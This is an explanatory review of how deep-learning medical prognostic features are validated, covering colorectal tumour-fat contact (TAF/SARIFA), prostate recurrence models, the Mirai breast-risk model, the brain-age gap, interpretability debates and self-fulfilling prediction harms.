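For widespread TAF, κ was 0.69, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about two-thirds of patients. Studies of a sign pathologists already look for on H&E slides, tumour inside lymphatic and blood vessels, have reported lower κ values of 0.23 to 0.28.

The hazard ratios below are adjusted for stage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

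| Comparison | Death from any cause (123 deaths) | Death from the cancer (36 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, compared with less | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| One place, compared with none | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places, compared with none | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, compared with none | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

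The first row is the main comparison, which the researchers had chosen in advance. It supports an association with death from any cause, but the result for death from the cancer is inconclusive. L'Imperio and colleagues describe the association as depending on the quantity of TAF, but only widespread TAF was associated with a higher hazard. The two middle groups are too small to rule out a modest effect.

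The patients came from a different country than those in the original study, but the research teams overlapped. Google, which developed the model, partly funded the work, and its employees helped design and analyse it. Microsatellite status was missing for 67% of the patients, so the researchers couldn't properly check whether TAF is related to microsatellite instability (MSI), which accounted for much of the apparent success in predicting BRAF mutations.

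### Does the tumour have to touch the fat?

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had independently described a similar sign, which they call SARIFA. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if a tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, directly touches fat cells at the tumour's edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) looked for direct contact in the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published. They found it in 67% of the 175 TAF patches and in none of the 125 patches without TAF. All 25 patches closest to the centre of the cluster showed contact.

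This agreement is stronger evidence than a pathologist's after-the-fact description of a cluster, because the Augsburg group had defined its sign without the model. The two signs still differ. In many TAF patches, a thin layer of other tissue separated tumour from fat, and some patches contained only mucus, inflammation or nerve cells that resembled cancer.

The researchers then examined 138 TCGA tumours without direct contact, 45 of which had TAF. Survival did not differ significantly between patients with and without TAF, so the researchers suggest that direct contact accounts for most of the difference in outcome. The evidence for this is weak because the group was small and overall survival tended to be shorter with TAF (p = 0.22), so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of nearby fat.

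The evidence that direct contact between tumour and fat cells predicts survival is much stronger. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled results adjusted for other risk factors. In seven cohorts with 5,932 patients, contact was associated with a 77% higher hazard of death from the cancer (hazard ratio 1.77, confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). For death from any cause, the hazard ratio was 1.53 in five cohorts. The results were similar across cohorts, and one study found the association separately in T3 and T4 tumours. But all the studies were retrospective, there were too few to test for publication bias, and some of the review's authors first described the sign.

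A second survival model's scores are also associated with contact between tumour and fat. In *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a model that a different team had trained on other patients. Among 349 patients, those whose tumours touched fat had 8.44 times the odds of a high-risk classification (confidence interval 4.46 to 17.2), after adjustment for depth and lymph node status. Fat contact, depth and lymph node status together explained 30% of the variation in the model's scores. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* describes a third model, which associated spread to the lymph nodes with a similar pattern of inflamed fat and occasional tumour cells. TAF is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

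### What is known about its biology

The favoured explanation is that tumour cells use fat as fuel. In the 2024 comparison of TAF with SARIFA, tumours with TAF had higher activity of FABP4 and CD36, two genes that help cells take up and transport fatty acids. However, the RNA came from whole pieces of tissue, and these genes are also highly active in fat cells. Among tumours with TAF, those with direct contact also had higher activity of ADIPOQ and PLIN1, which are typical of fat cells. Samples that contained more fat would give the same results. Measuring gene activity in the tumour cells alone would distinguish these explanations. Earlier studies by the group did find more of the FABP4 and CD36 proteins in tumours with contact.

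In two Finnish cohorts, tumours that touched fat also contained fewer T cells and more of a type of macrophage associated with immune suppression. These immune differences could come before the contact or result from it, according to the 2026 meta-analysis.

Wulczyn and colleagues suggested that TAF might reflect obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, which can both affect the amount of fat in the bowel wall. None of the six studies in the meta-analysis lists body mass index among its adjustments, so whether TAF reflects obesity remains unsettled. TAF might also be a sign of a tumour with an irregular, infiltrating edge, which pathologists already associate with a poor outlook.

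Experiments could show whether fat makes these tumours more dangerous. In ovarian cancer, researchers have found that fat cells raise FABP4 in cancer cells and promote their spread, and that blocking FABP4 reduces tumours in laboratory models. A similar effect in bowel cancer is plausible, but these findings don't show that contact with fat shortens bowel cancer patients' lives. TAF is a reproducible visible sign, and its link to survival is fairly well supported, but its biological meaning is uncertain.

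### A prostate model at an earlier stage

The neuropathologists in the glioblastoma study could name most of the tissue that their model responded to, and a recent prostate study had a similar result. In *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients' prostate-specific antigen (PSA) would rise again after surgery, an early sign that the cancer has returned. They compared their model with CAPRA-S, a score based on PSA, Gleason grade and how far the cancer has spread.

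| Test cohort | Patients | c-index, CAPRA-S | c-index, CAPRA-S and slide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijmegen, Netherlands | 100 | 0.725 | 0.788 |
| United States | 723 | 0.761 | 0.779 |
| Belo Horizonte, Brazil | 421 | 0.772 | 0.788 |
| Cologne, Germany | 330 | 0.747 | 0.749 |

The gain was largest in the small group from the hospital that had supplied most of the training data, and almost zero in Cologne. The comparison also favours the slide model, because Grisi and colleagues fitted the combined score to the same patients they tested it on. They also inferred some CAPRA-S items from the tumour's stage when data were missing, which could make CAPRA-S less accurate than it would be in a clinic.

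To explain the predictions, the researchers removed one patch at a time from the slides of the 100 Nijmegen patients and recorded how the predicted risk changed. A pathologist reviewed five clusters of the most influential patches. Patches that raised the predicted risk often contained cribriform glands, fused glands or single cancer cells, all known signs of aggressive disease. Patches that lowered it mostly showed benign tissue or well-formed glands.

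Another cluster that raised the risk contained muscle and fibrous tissue with little or no cancer. Grisi and colleagues present it as a possible prognostic signal beyond the tumour, but say it could also reflect features of particular patients or slides. To tell which, they would need to find the same pattern in the other cohorts and have several pathologists score it without knowing the outcomes, as happened with TAF. The patterns may not explain the gains in the table, because they came from a version of the model built on the foundation model Virchow2, while the gains came from a version with a smaller network, Prost40M. In Brazil, the Virchow2 version added nothing detectable to CAPRA-S (hazard ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.16).

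### Mirai and the difference between left and right breasts

Mirai estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer in each of the next five years. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*, it uses the four standard mammogram images, two of each breast. One part of the network computes features from each image, a second combines them, a third predicts known risk factors, and a fourth calculates the risk for each year. Its developers trained it on 210,819 examinations from 56,786 patients in Boston.

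According to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, a 2025 review, Mirai had a c-index of 0.76 to 0.81 in test groups from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a lower c-index of 0.63 in Mexico. On one make of scanner the c-index was 0.55, but the interval (0.4 to 0.7) is too wide to establish that the scanner was responsible.

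In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) tested whether Mirai works by comparing the two breasts. They kept the part of Mirai that computes features from each image and replaced the rest with a simple calculation of how much those features differ between matching places in the left and right breasts. The test used 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, according to Health Tech World's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*.

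AsymMirai predicted cancer within one year with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and cancer within five years with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.71 for Mirai. Donnelly and colleagues concluded that local differences between the breasts were key to Mirai's reasoning. AsymMirai's accuracy shows that these differences contain much of the predictive information, but not whether Mirai uses them. The two models' scores correlated at about 0.7, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. A more direct test would replace the images of one breast with mirror images of the other and measure how much Mirai's predictions change.

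AsymMirai is also only partly interpretable. It shows where the breasts differ, but it measures the difference in Mirai's learned features, so the difference could be in density, texture or early signs of a tumour.

### Lasting risk or cancers already present?

A woman's mammogram can predict cancer either because her breast tissue makes cancer more likely or because a small cancer is already there. The importance of left-right differences supports the second explanation. Dense tissue, a well-known risk factor, usually affects both breasts, while a tumour normally grows in one. But a lasting local abnormality could also make the breasts differ.

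*Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* describes a model about as accurate as Mirai. Its AUROC was 0.90 for one-year risk and between 0.78 and 0.84 for two- to five-year risk. A drop like this would be expected if some of the cancers were already visible on the mammograms. Even the two- to five-year figures may include cancers diagnosed in the first year, because five-year risk normally counts everyone diagnosed within five years.

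Models trained only to find existing cancers also predict future ones. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, another 2025 review, cites a comparison in which Mirai had a five-year AUROC of 0.67, three detection models had 0.63 to 0.65, and Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard questionnaire-based risk model, had 0.61.

A simple calculation shows how much early detection could contribute. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.90 for cancers that are already visible and 0.50 for all others. If a share s of the cancers diagnosed within five years are already visible, the overall AUROC is

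0.90s + 0.50(1 − s)

Mirai could reach an AUROC of 0.67 without any information about lasting risk only if the share s were about 43%. If s were 20%, early detection would give an AUROC of only 0.58, and something else would have to explain the rest of Mirai's performance.

*Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* (2024) compared two mammograms from each woman, one from the screening visit at which her cancer was found and one from about three years earlier, when screening had found nothing. Mirai and three detection models ranked in the same order on both sets of mammograms, with Mirai first. AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.89 for the later mammograms and 0.59 to 0.67 for the earlier ones. The models also predicted cancers better if the tumours were large when found, and large tumours are more likely to have been present three years earlier.

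Mirai still had an AUROC of 0.64 for tumours that were under 10 mm when found, while the detection models were close to chance. Many of these tumours would have been tiny or absent three years earlier, which suggests that Mirai also responds to something that precedes a visible cancer. The evidence best supports the view that its score mixes early detection with longer-term risk in unknown proportions. Testing it only on women who remain free of cancer for several years after the mammogram would help separate the two.

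### How age prediction produces a brain age gap

For brain age, researchers train a model on scans of healthy people to predict how old they are. They then apply it to other people and calculate

gap = predicted age − true age

If a model predicts an age of 66 from a 60-year-old's brain scan, the gap is +6 years. Researchers often interpret a positive gap as a sign that the brain is ageing faster than normal.

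The gap has a statistical bias, because a scan gives imprecise information about age. A model that minimises its average squared error will therefore keep its predictions closer to the average age of the training group. This is regression to the mean. If predicted and true age have a correlation of r, then for an ordinary linear model

average predicted age = mean age + r² × (true age − mean age)

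With a mean age of 60 and a correlation of 0.8, r² is 0.64, which gives:

| True age | Average predicted age | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 47.2 | +7.2 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 80 | 72.8 | −7.2 |

Young people's brains therefore appear older than they are, and old people's brains appear younger. If patients with a disease are 70 on average and the healthy comparison group is 60, the patients' average gap will be 3.6 years lower even if the disease has no effect. A disease that made brains look 3.6 years older would therefore appear to have no effect in this comparison. Researchers usually correct for this by fitting a line to the gap against age in healthy people, then subtracting the line's value at each person's age from that person's gap.

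Age bias can't explain the best-known result linking brain age to death. Cole, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Brain age predicts mortality*, studied 669 Scottish people born in 1936 and scanned at about age 73, so the bias was nearly the same for everyone. Each extra year of predicted age was associated with a 6.1% higher risk of death by about age 80. People with older-looking brains also had weaker grips, walked more slowly and scored lower on tests of reasoning.

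But brain age did not improve the prediction of death once the researchers included the volumes of grey matter and of the fluid around the brain. As with the radiomic signature for lung cancer, simple volumes contained most of the prognostic information. Because the brain shrinks with age, this result doesn't make brain age invalid, but it does mean that the link with mortality is no evidence that the model found a more specific ageing process.

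### Does the gap show how fast a brain is ageing?

A single scan can't show whether a brain is ageing quickly or has always looked old for its age. Suppose one person's brain has looked four years older than average since early adulthood and ages at the normal rate. Another person's brain looked average at 50 but has since aged 1.2 years for every calendar year. At 70, both have a brain-age gap of +4 years. At 60, the first person's gap was also +4 but the second's was only +2, so comparing scans from both ages would distinguish them.

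Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Individual variations in "brain age" relate to early-life factors more than to longitudinal brain change*, used repeated scans to test the construct validity of the brain-age gap, which is commonly interpreted as a measure of the rate of ageing. If that interpretation is right, the gap should be associated with how fast the brain changes. They trained models on about 38,000 people in the UK Biobank and applied them to others who had been scanned more than once. The gap at one time was not associated with the speed of change, either in these people or in a separate European collection.

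The gap was instead associated with birth weight and genetic variants linked to brain age. Both are fixed by birth, so the researchers concluded that much of the gap reflects lifelong differences in brain structure. The first of the two people in the example fits this conclusion, although birth weight and genes could also affect ageing later in life.

Brain changes over a few years are small and hard to measure, which could hide a real association but is unlikely to hide a strong one. The UK Biobank test included nearly 1,400 people, each scanned twice. If the true correlation between gap and rate of change were 0.3, and only 30% of the variation in measured change were real, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.3 = 0.16, which a sample of that size would almost certainly detect.

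Later work mostly supports the result. Korbmacher, Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Sectional Brain Age Assessments Are Limited in Predicting Future Brain Change*, used several types of MRI and again found insufficient evidence that brain age reflects the rate of ageing. Their study is only partly independent of the earlier one, because it also used the UK Biobank and the two share an author. Smith, Miller and Nichols (2025), in *Characterising ongoing brain aging and baseline effects from cross-sectional data*, concluded from a mathematical analysis that lifelong differences probably dominate the brain age gap under the most common methods.

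These findings concern differences among mostly healthy adults. Alzheimer's disease destroys brain tissue, so a large gap in a patient with the disease may well reflect recent loss.

### Why a more accurate model can give a less useful gap

Training a brain-age model for accuracy can also work against its intended use. If a model predicted everyone's age perfectly, the gap between predicted and actual age would be zero for everyone and would carry no information about health.

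The problem can arise even when accuracy is far from perfect. Suppose a scan provides two estimates of age with independent errors. The first is typically off by 2 years, and a certain disease doesn't affect it. The second is typically off by 6 years, and the disease raises it by 10 years. The most accurate combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared typical error, so the first gets 90% of the weight and the second gets 10%.

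| Model | Typical error | Effect of disease on the gap | Effect divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second estimate alone | 6.0 years | 10 years | 1.7 |
| Most accurate combination | 1.9 years | 1 year | 0.5 |

The combination is about three times as accurate at predicting age but much worse at separating patients from healthy people. Training gave little weight to the part of the scan that changes with disease, because that part varies more among people of the same age.

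In *MRI signatures of brain age and disease over the lifespan*, Bashyam and colleagues (2020) trained a deep network to predict age from 11,729 scans and compared versions that fitted age more or less closely. Moderately accurate versions separated patients from healthy people significantly better than the most accurate ones in two of the four disease groups tested. Very loosely fitted models can also separate the groups poorly, because the differences between their predicted ages and people's actual ages are mostly noise.

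*A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies* (Jirsaraie et al., 2023) found more mixed results. Models that combined several types of scan were the most accurate and also sensitive to chronic brain disorders. Models that used only functional MRI, which records brain activity indirectly, were less accurate but sensitive to a broader range of traits. More accurate models therefore aren't always less sensitive to disease, but accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model.

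One alternative is to train the model on a measured rate of ageing. *DunedinPACNI estimates the longitudinal Pace of Aging from a single brain image* (Whitman and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of 860 New Zealanders aged 45. Researchers had followed these people for about two decades and used repeated measurements of organs such as the heart, kidneys and lungs to calculate how fast each person was ageing. The model learned to predict that rate from one scan.

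In other groups of people, a faster predicted rate of ageing was associated with faster brain shrinkage, later dementia and earlier death. These associations were similar to or stronger than those for the brain age gap, which lacked evidence of a link with later shrinkage in the UK Biobank. The link found here suggests that a single scan can contain some information about the rate of ageing, even though a model trained to predict age may not extract it. But this model was trained to predict the ageing of the whole body, so its score may partly reflect heart or kidney health and isn't a specific measure of how fast the brain is ageing.

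## Does it matter what a feature measures if it predicts well?

Researchers disagree about whether accurate prediction is enough to justify using a model in medicine, partly because they have different uses in mind. For example, a doctor who wants to know which patients will develop dementia may not mind that a score computed from brain scans partly reflects heart health.

### The case for validated performance

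People who consider validated performance sufficient argue that it is normal in medicine to use treatments whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Knowledge of what causes disease is so incomplete that trial results are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

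Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital that rejects an accurate model for a simpler, less accurate one will miss disease it could have found. It should instead ask for tests of the model on the exact task, in varied patients, followed by a trial against usual care.

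Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, add that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. The tests of heatmaps support this, since the maps that best matched experts' outlines on chest X-rays depended too little on what the network had learned. But Ghassemi still recommends explanations for auditing systems and catching flaws, according to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on one of Ghassemi's talks. An audit can look for patterns across many patients, such as the group of HPV-positive slides that all came from the tonsil.

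Critics reply that a prediction helps only if doctors interpret it correctly and patients accept it, so a less accurate model that doctors understand could lead to better health. This is possible, but testing it would require a trial that compares patients' outcomes with each model. The reply is therefore a reason to test models in practice rather than judge them by accuracy alone.

### The case for readable models

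*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that researchers should build models that people can interpret from the start, instead of trying to explain models whose workings people can't follow. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) applies this argument to survival prediction. The paper warns that an accurate black box may exploit a spurious correlation that nobody notices until it causes errors. One of its suggestions is a Cox model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so that doctors can see which few factors determine the risk score.

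A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as having a lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld it from people who depended on it. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

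Those who defend relying on validated performance answer that the network correctly predicted death under usual care, as it was trained to do, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. That is true, but someone has to notice the mismatch, which is easier when the model's weight for asthma can be read.

Even when people can read a model, they may not know what its features measure. The radiomic signature for heterogeneity was readable, yet researchers took more than four years to show that it mostly tracked tumour volume.

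### Evidence that links a model to the disease

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that the debate concentrates too much on how models work. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a disease through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the disease. She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

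- One network identifies melanoma from photographs. The link is strong because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is evidence of cancer.
- Another predicts many diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.
- The last predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, with an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers presented it as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But it also relied on grooming and on how people pose for profile pictures, which those hormones don't explain.

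The melanoma example is weaker than it looks, because knowing that moles reveal cancer doesn't show that a particular network responds to the mole. The skin cancer network that relied on doctors' ink marks did not respond to the mole consistently. A strong link therefore needs evidence that the model's features follow a visible property and that the property is related to the disease. Getting the first kind of evidence requires some knowledge of how the model works, which Sullivan's critics say she undervalues.

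In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues, against Sullivan, that a model trained on patients' data already has an empirical connection to them, but researchers don't know the causal mechanism behind the associations it has found. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty". The contact between tumour and fat in colon cancer fits this description well, because its association with survival has been confirmed in several cohorts but nobody has established why the association exists. The radiomic signature had a more basic problem, since researchers did not yet know which property of the tumour was associated with survival.

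In a later article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that the more harm a mistaken conclusion could do, the more external validation and transparency researchers should demand. How much it matters what a feature measures therefore depends on how people use the prediction.

### Ranking patients at the same hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to see its highest-risk patients first after surgery. If a score has ranked that hospital's recent patients accurately, and the scanners, treatments and mix of patients stay the same, the score will probably remain useful even if every feature in it is a proxy.

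The hospital should still compare the score with the information it already has. A texture feature that predicts outcome only because it tracks tumour volume adds nothing if the volume is in the records. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author of the study by Dawood and colleagues, says in the University of Warwick press release that a slide model no more informative than a pathologist's grade hasn't advanced the field.

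According to the release, slide models can be useful for triage, screening and supplementary decision support, but people should not yet see them as replacements for molecular tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a mutation, and a slide model detects 95% of them but also flags 40% of the other 900. If the hospital uses the model for triage, it sends 95 + 360 = 455 patients for the molecular test. The other 545 avoid the test, including five whose mutations are missed. If the hospital uses the model instead of the test, 360 of the 455 positive results will be wrong.

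Even for triage, it can matter what the model detects. If a model that predicts BRAF mutations relies on microsatellite instability (MSI), the patients it misses will mostly be those with the mutation but without MSI. The hospital would then keep missing the same kind of patient, which an overall detection rate of 95% would not show.

### Moving to a new hospital

When a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, the correlations that made a proxy useful may be weaker there. Knowing what the features measure helps predict whether this will happen. A feature that correlates with tumour volume should transfer well if the new hospital outlines tumours in a similar way, but one that correlates with stain colour probably won't.

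A hospital could test a model on its own patients without knowing what the model's features measure. But if the model predicts five-year survival, the hospital would have to wait five years for new patients' outcomes or use old cases, for which treatments and scanners may have been different. Evidence about what a feature measures is most valuable when such a test would be slow or too small to be reliable.

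The requirement is stricter if the hospital wants to use a feature as a measurement, for example to compare its patients' immune cell density with that of patients elsewhere. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, points out that two models can be equally accurate, well calibrated and robust but measure different things. She imagines two learned thermometers that pass the usual tests of accuracy but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. Engineers would treat this disagreement as a sign that at least one device doesn't measure temperature reliably, rather than as random noise.

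Žliobaitė therefore proposes testing for "measurement stability". Models from the same training procedure, for instance after retraining on new data, should give the same values for the same observations, apart from permitted changes of scale. This test would reveal some of the differences between models that accuracy does not measure. But like any comparison between training runs, it would miss a proxy that every version of the model uses.

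### Choosing a treatment

In medicine, a prognostic biomarker indicates how a patient's disease is likely to develop, while a predictive biomarker indicates whether a patient will benefit more or less from a particular treatment than other patients. "Predictive" has a broader meaning in machine learning, where it applies to any feature that helps forecast an outcome.

Suppose a trial assigns patients at random to a standard or a new treatment. For each of two features, half of the patients in each arm have a high value and half have a low one. The table shows the share of patients alive after two years:

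| Feature | Standard treatment | New treatment | Benefit of new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture low | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Texture high | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Immune cell density low | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Immune cell density high | 50% | 80% | +30 points |

Texture is prognostic, since survival differs by 30 points between low and high values in both arms. But patients gain 10 points from the new treatment whatever their texture value, so texture is not predictive of treatment benefit and cannot help a doctor choose between the treatments.

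Immune cell density predicts survival under standard treatment less well than texture does, with an AUROC of 0.55 compared with 0.65, but it is the only one of the two that can guide the choice of treatment. If only patients with a high immune cell density had the new treatment, 70% of all patients would survive, compared with 65% if everyone had it. Researchers who studied only patients given the standard treatment would prefer texture, and could not discover from their data that immune cell density is more useful.

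A prognostic feature can help doctors decide whether a treatment is worthwhile if patients at higher risk gain more from it, as doctors expect with cholesterol-lowering drugs. A drug that prevents a fifth of deaths saves ten in 100 patients whose risk of death is 50%, but only one in 100 whose risk is 5%. For the low-risk group, side effects may outweigh the benefit. This reasoning works whatever the feature measures, provided the drug prevents the same share of deaths in both groups.

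What a feature measures matters more when it replaces a test that doctors already use to select a drug. If a trial selected patients by a molecular test for BRAF mutations, its results apply to patients with those mutations. A slide model that mostly detects microsatellite instability would select a partly different group, including patients without BRAF mutations, for whom the trial provides no evidence. But if a randomised trial showed that patients with a high image score benefit from a drug, doctors could reasonably use the score without knowing what it measures.

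### When accurate predictions cause harm

Even a model that measures its target property perfectly can harm patients if doctors base the wrong decision on its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital predicts survival from how fast each tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are expected to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

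Some illustrative numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, and radiotherapy does not affect survival when the tumour grows slowly:

| Tumour growth | Alive at 6 months, everyone treated | Alive at 6 months, model guides treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. Anyone monitoring only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

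A model can score worse because it helps patients. Suppose 40 of 100 patients the model labels high-risk and 10 of 100 it labels low-risk would have a heart attack without treatment. If doctors treat the high-risk group and only 15 of them have one, the total falls from 50 to 25. The AUROC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might withdraw it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examined calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive when only 20% do, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. They proved that a model well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients whose outcomes treatment doesn't affect, so it has neither helped nor harmed patients. The proof covers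 a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

Hospitals change many things at once, so comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced can mislead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers can use the model and others cannot. Comparing patient outcomes between the two groups shows whether using the model helps.

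Retraining a model on the results of its own predictions can entrench the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including people who have had a stem-cell transplant. More of these patients may then die without the treatment, which would seem to confirm the prediction. Nobody would find out if ECMO later improved enough to help them.

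*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Developers could also learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome. These remedies leave less data for training. Doctors may also have had good reasons to treat those patients, who could differ from the rest.

In the radiotherapy example, the hospital knew that it was using growth rate. That knowledge would not have prevented the harm by itself, but it gave the doctors a chance to recall that fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With an unnamed deep feature, they could not have made the connection, and only a trial would have exposed the mistake.

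### Claiming a discovery

Researchers who claim to have discovered that heterogeneous tumours are more dangerous need evidence that their feature measures heterogeneity, and accurate prediction can't replace that evidence. People who defend using opaque models with validated performance for specific tasks don't dispute this, and they warn against treating the associations in a model as causes.

*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) argues that many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships in observational data. Neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is therefore enough to show that a model has found the right mechanism. This also applies to explanations that experts supply afterwards. For example, "heterogeneity" was a coherent but mostly wrong explanation for the radiomic signature.

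Accuracy can support a more modest discovery. If a model predicts survival in new patients better than all the known risk factors combined, the images contain some further information about outcome. Sullivan adds that models can suggest hypotheses for other studies to test. A model suggested the tumour-fat pattern in colon cancer, and pathologists then tested it in other patients.

### What standards and regulators ask for

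Existing standards mostly concern whether measurements are repeatable and predictions are accurate. *Radiomics Quality Score 2.0* (2025) updates a widely used checklist for rating radiomics studies. The original 2017 version gave one of its 36 points for identifying and discussing biological correlates, so a study could score highly without any evidence of what its features measured.

The update gives more attention to fairness, explainability, quality control and harmonisation (making images from different scanners comparable). It also defines nine levels of readiness for clinical use. Harmonisation and quality control should help expose features that vary with the scanner, but explaining a model's prediction does not show that its features have biological meaning.

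Among the standards, a 2017 roadmap for cancer imaging biomarkers, written by experts convened by Cancer Research UK and a European cancer research organisation, calls most directly for biological evidence. It recommends working on three kinds of evidence in parallel: technical validation, which includes checking that repeat measurements agree; biological and clinical validation, which relates the biomarker to the disease and to patients' outcomes; and cost-effectiveness. For a feature described as a measure of immune infiltration, biological validation would include comparing it with immune cells in the tissue. The roadmap is advice for researchers and has no legal force.

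Regulators have concentrated on predictive performance. In the 2023 version of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed two sets of principles from the US Food and Drug Administration, published in 2021 and 2023, and a paper by the European Medicines Agency on AI in the development and use of medicines. All three recommend monitoring models after release, but the monitoring mostly concerns predictive performance. Such monitoring could miss the harm in the radiotherapy example, and it doesn't require evidence of what a feature measures.

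Regulators generally assess a medical device against its stated purpose, so a developer's description of a product can create a requirement to show what its features measure. A company that sells software to measure lymphocyte density should have to show that its output agrees with lymphocyte counts. If it sells the same software to predict survival, it may need to show only that the predictions are accurate.
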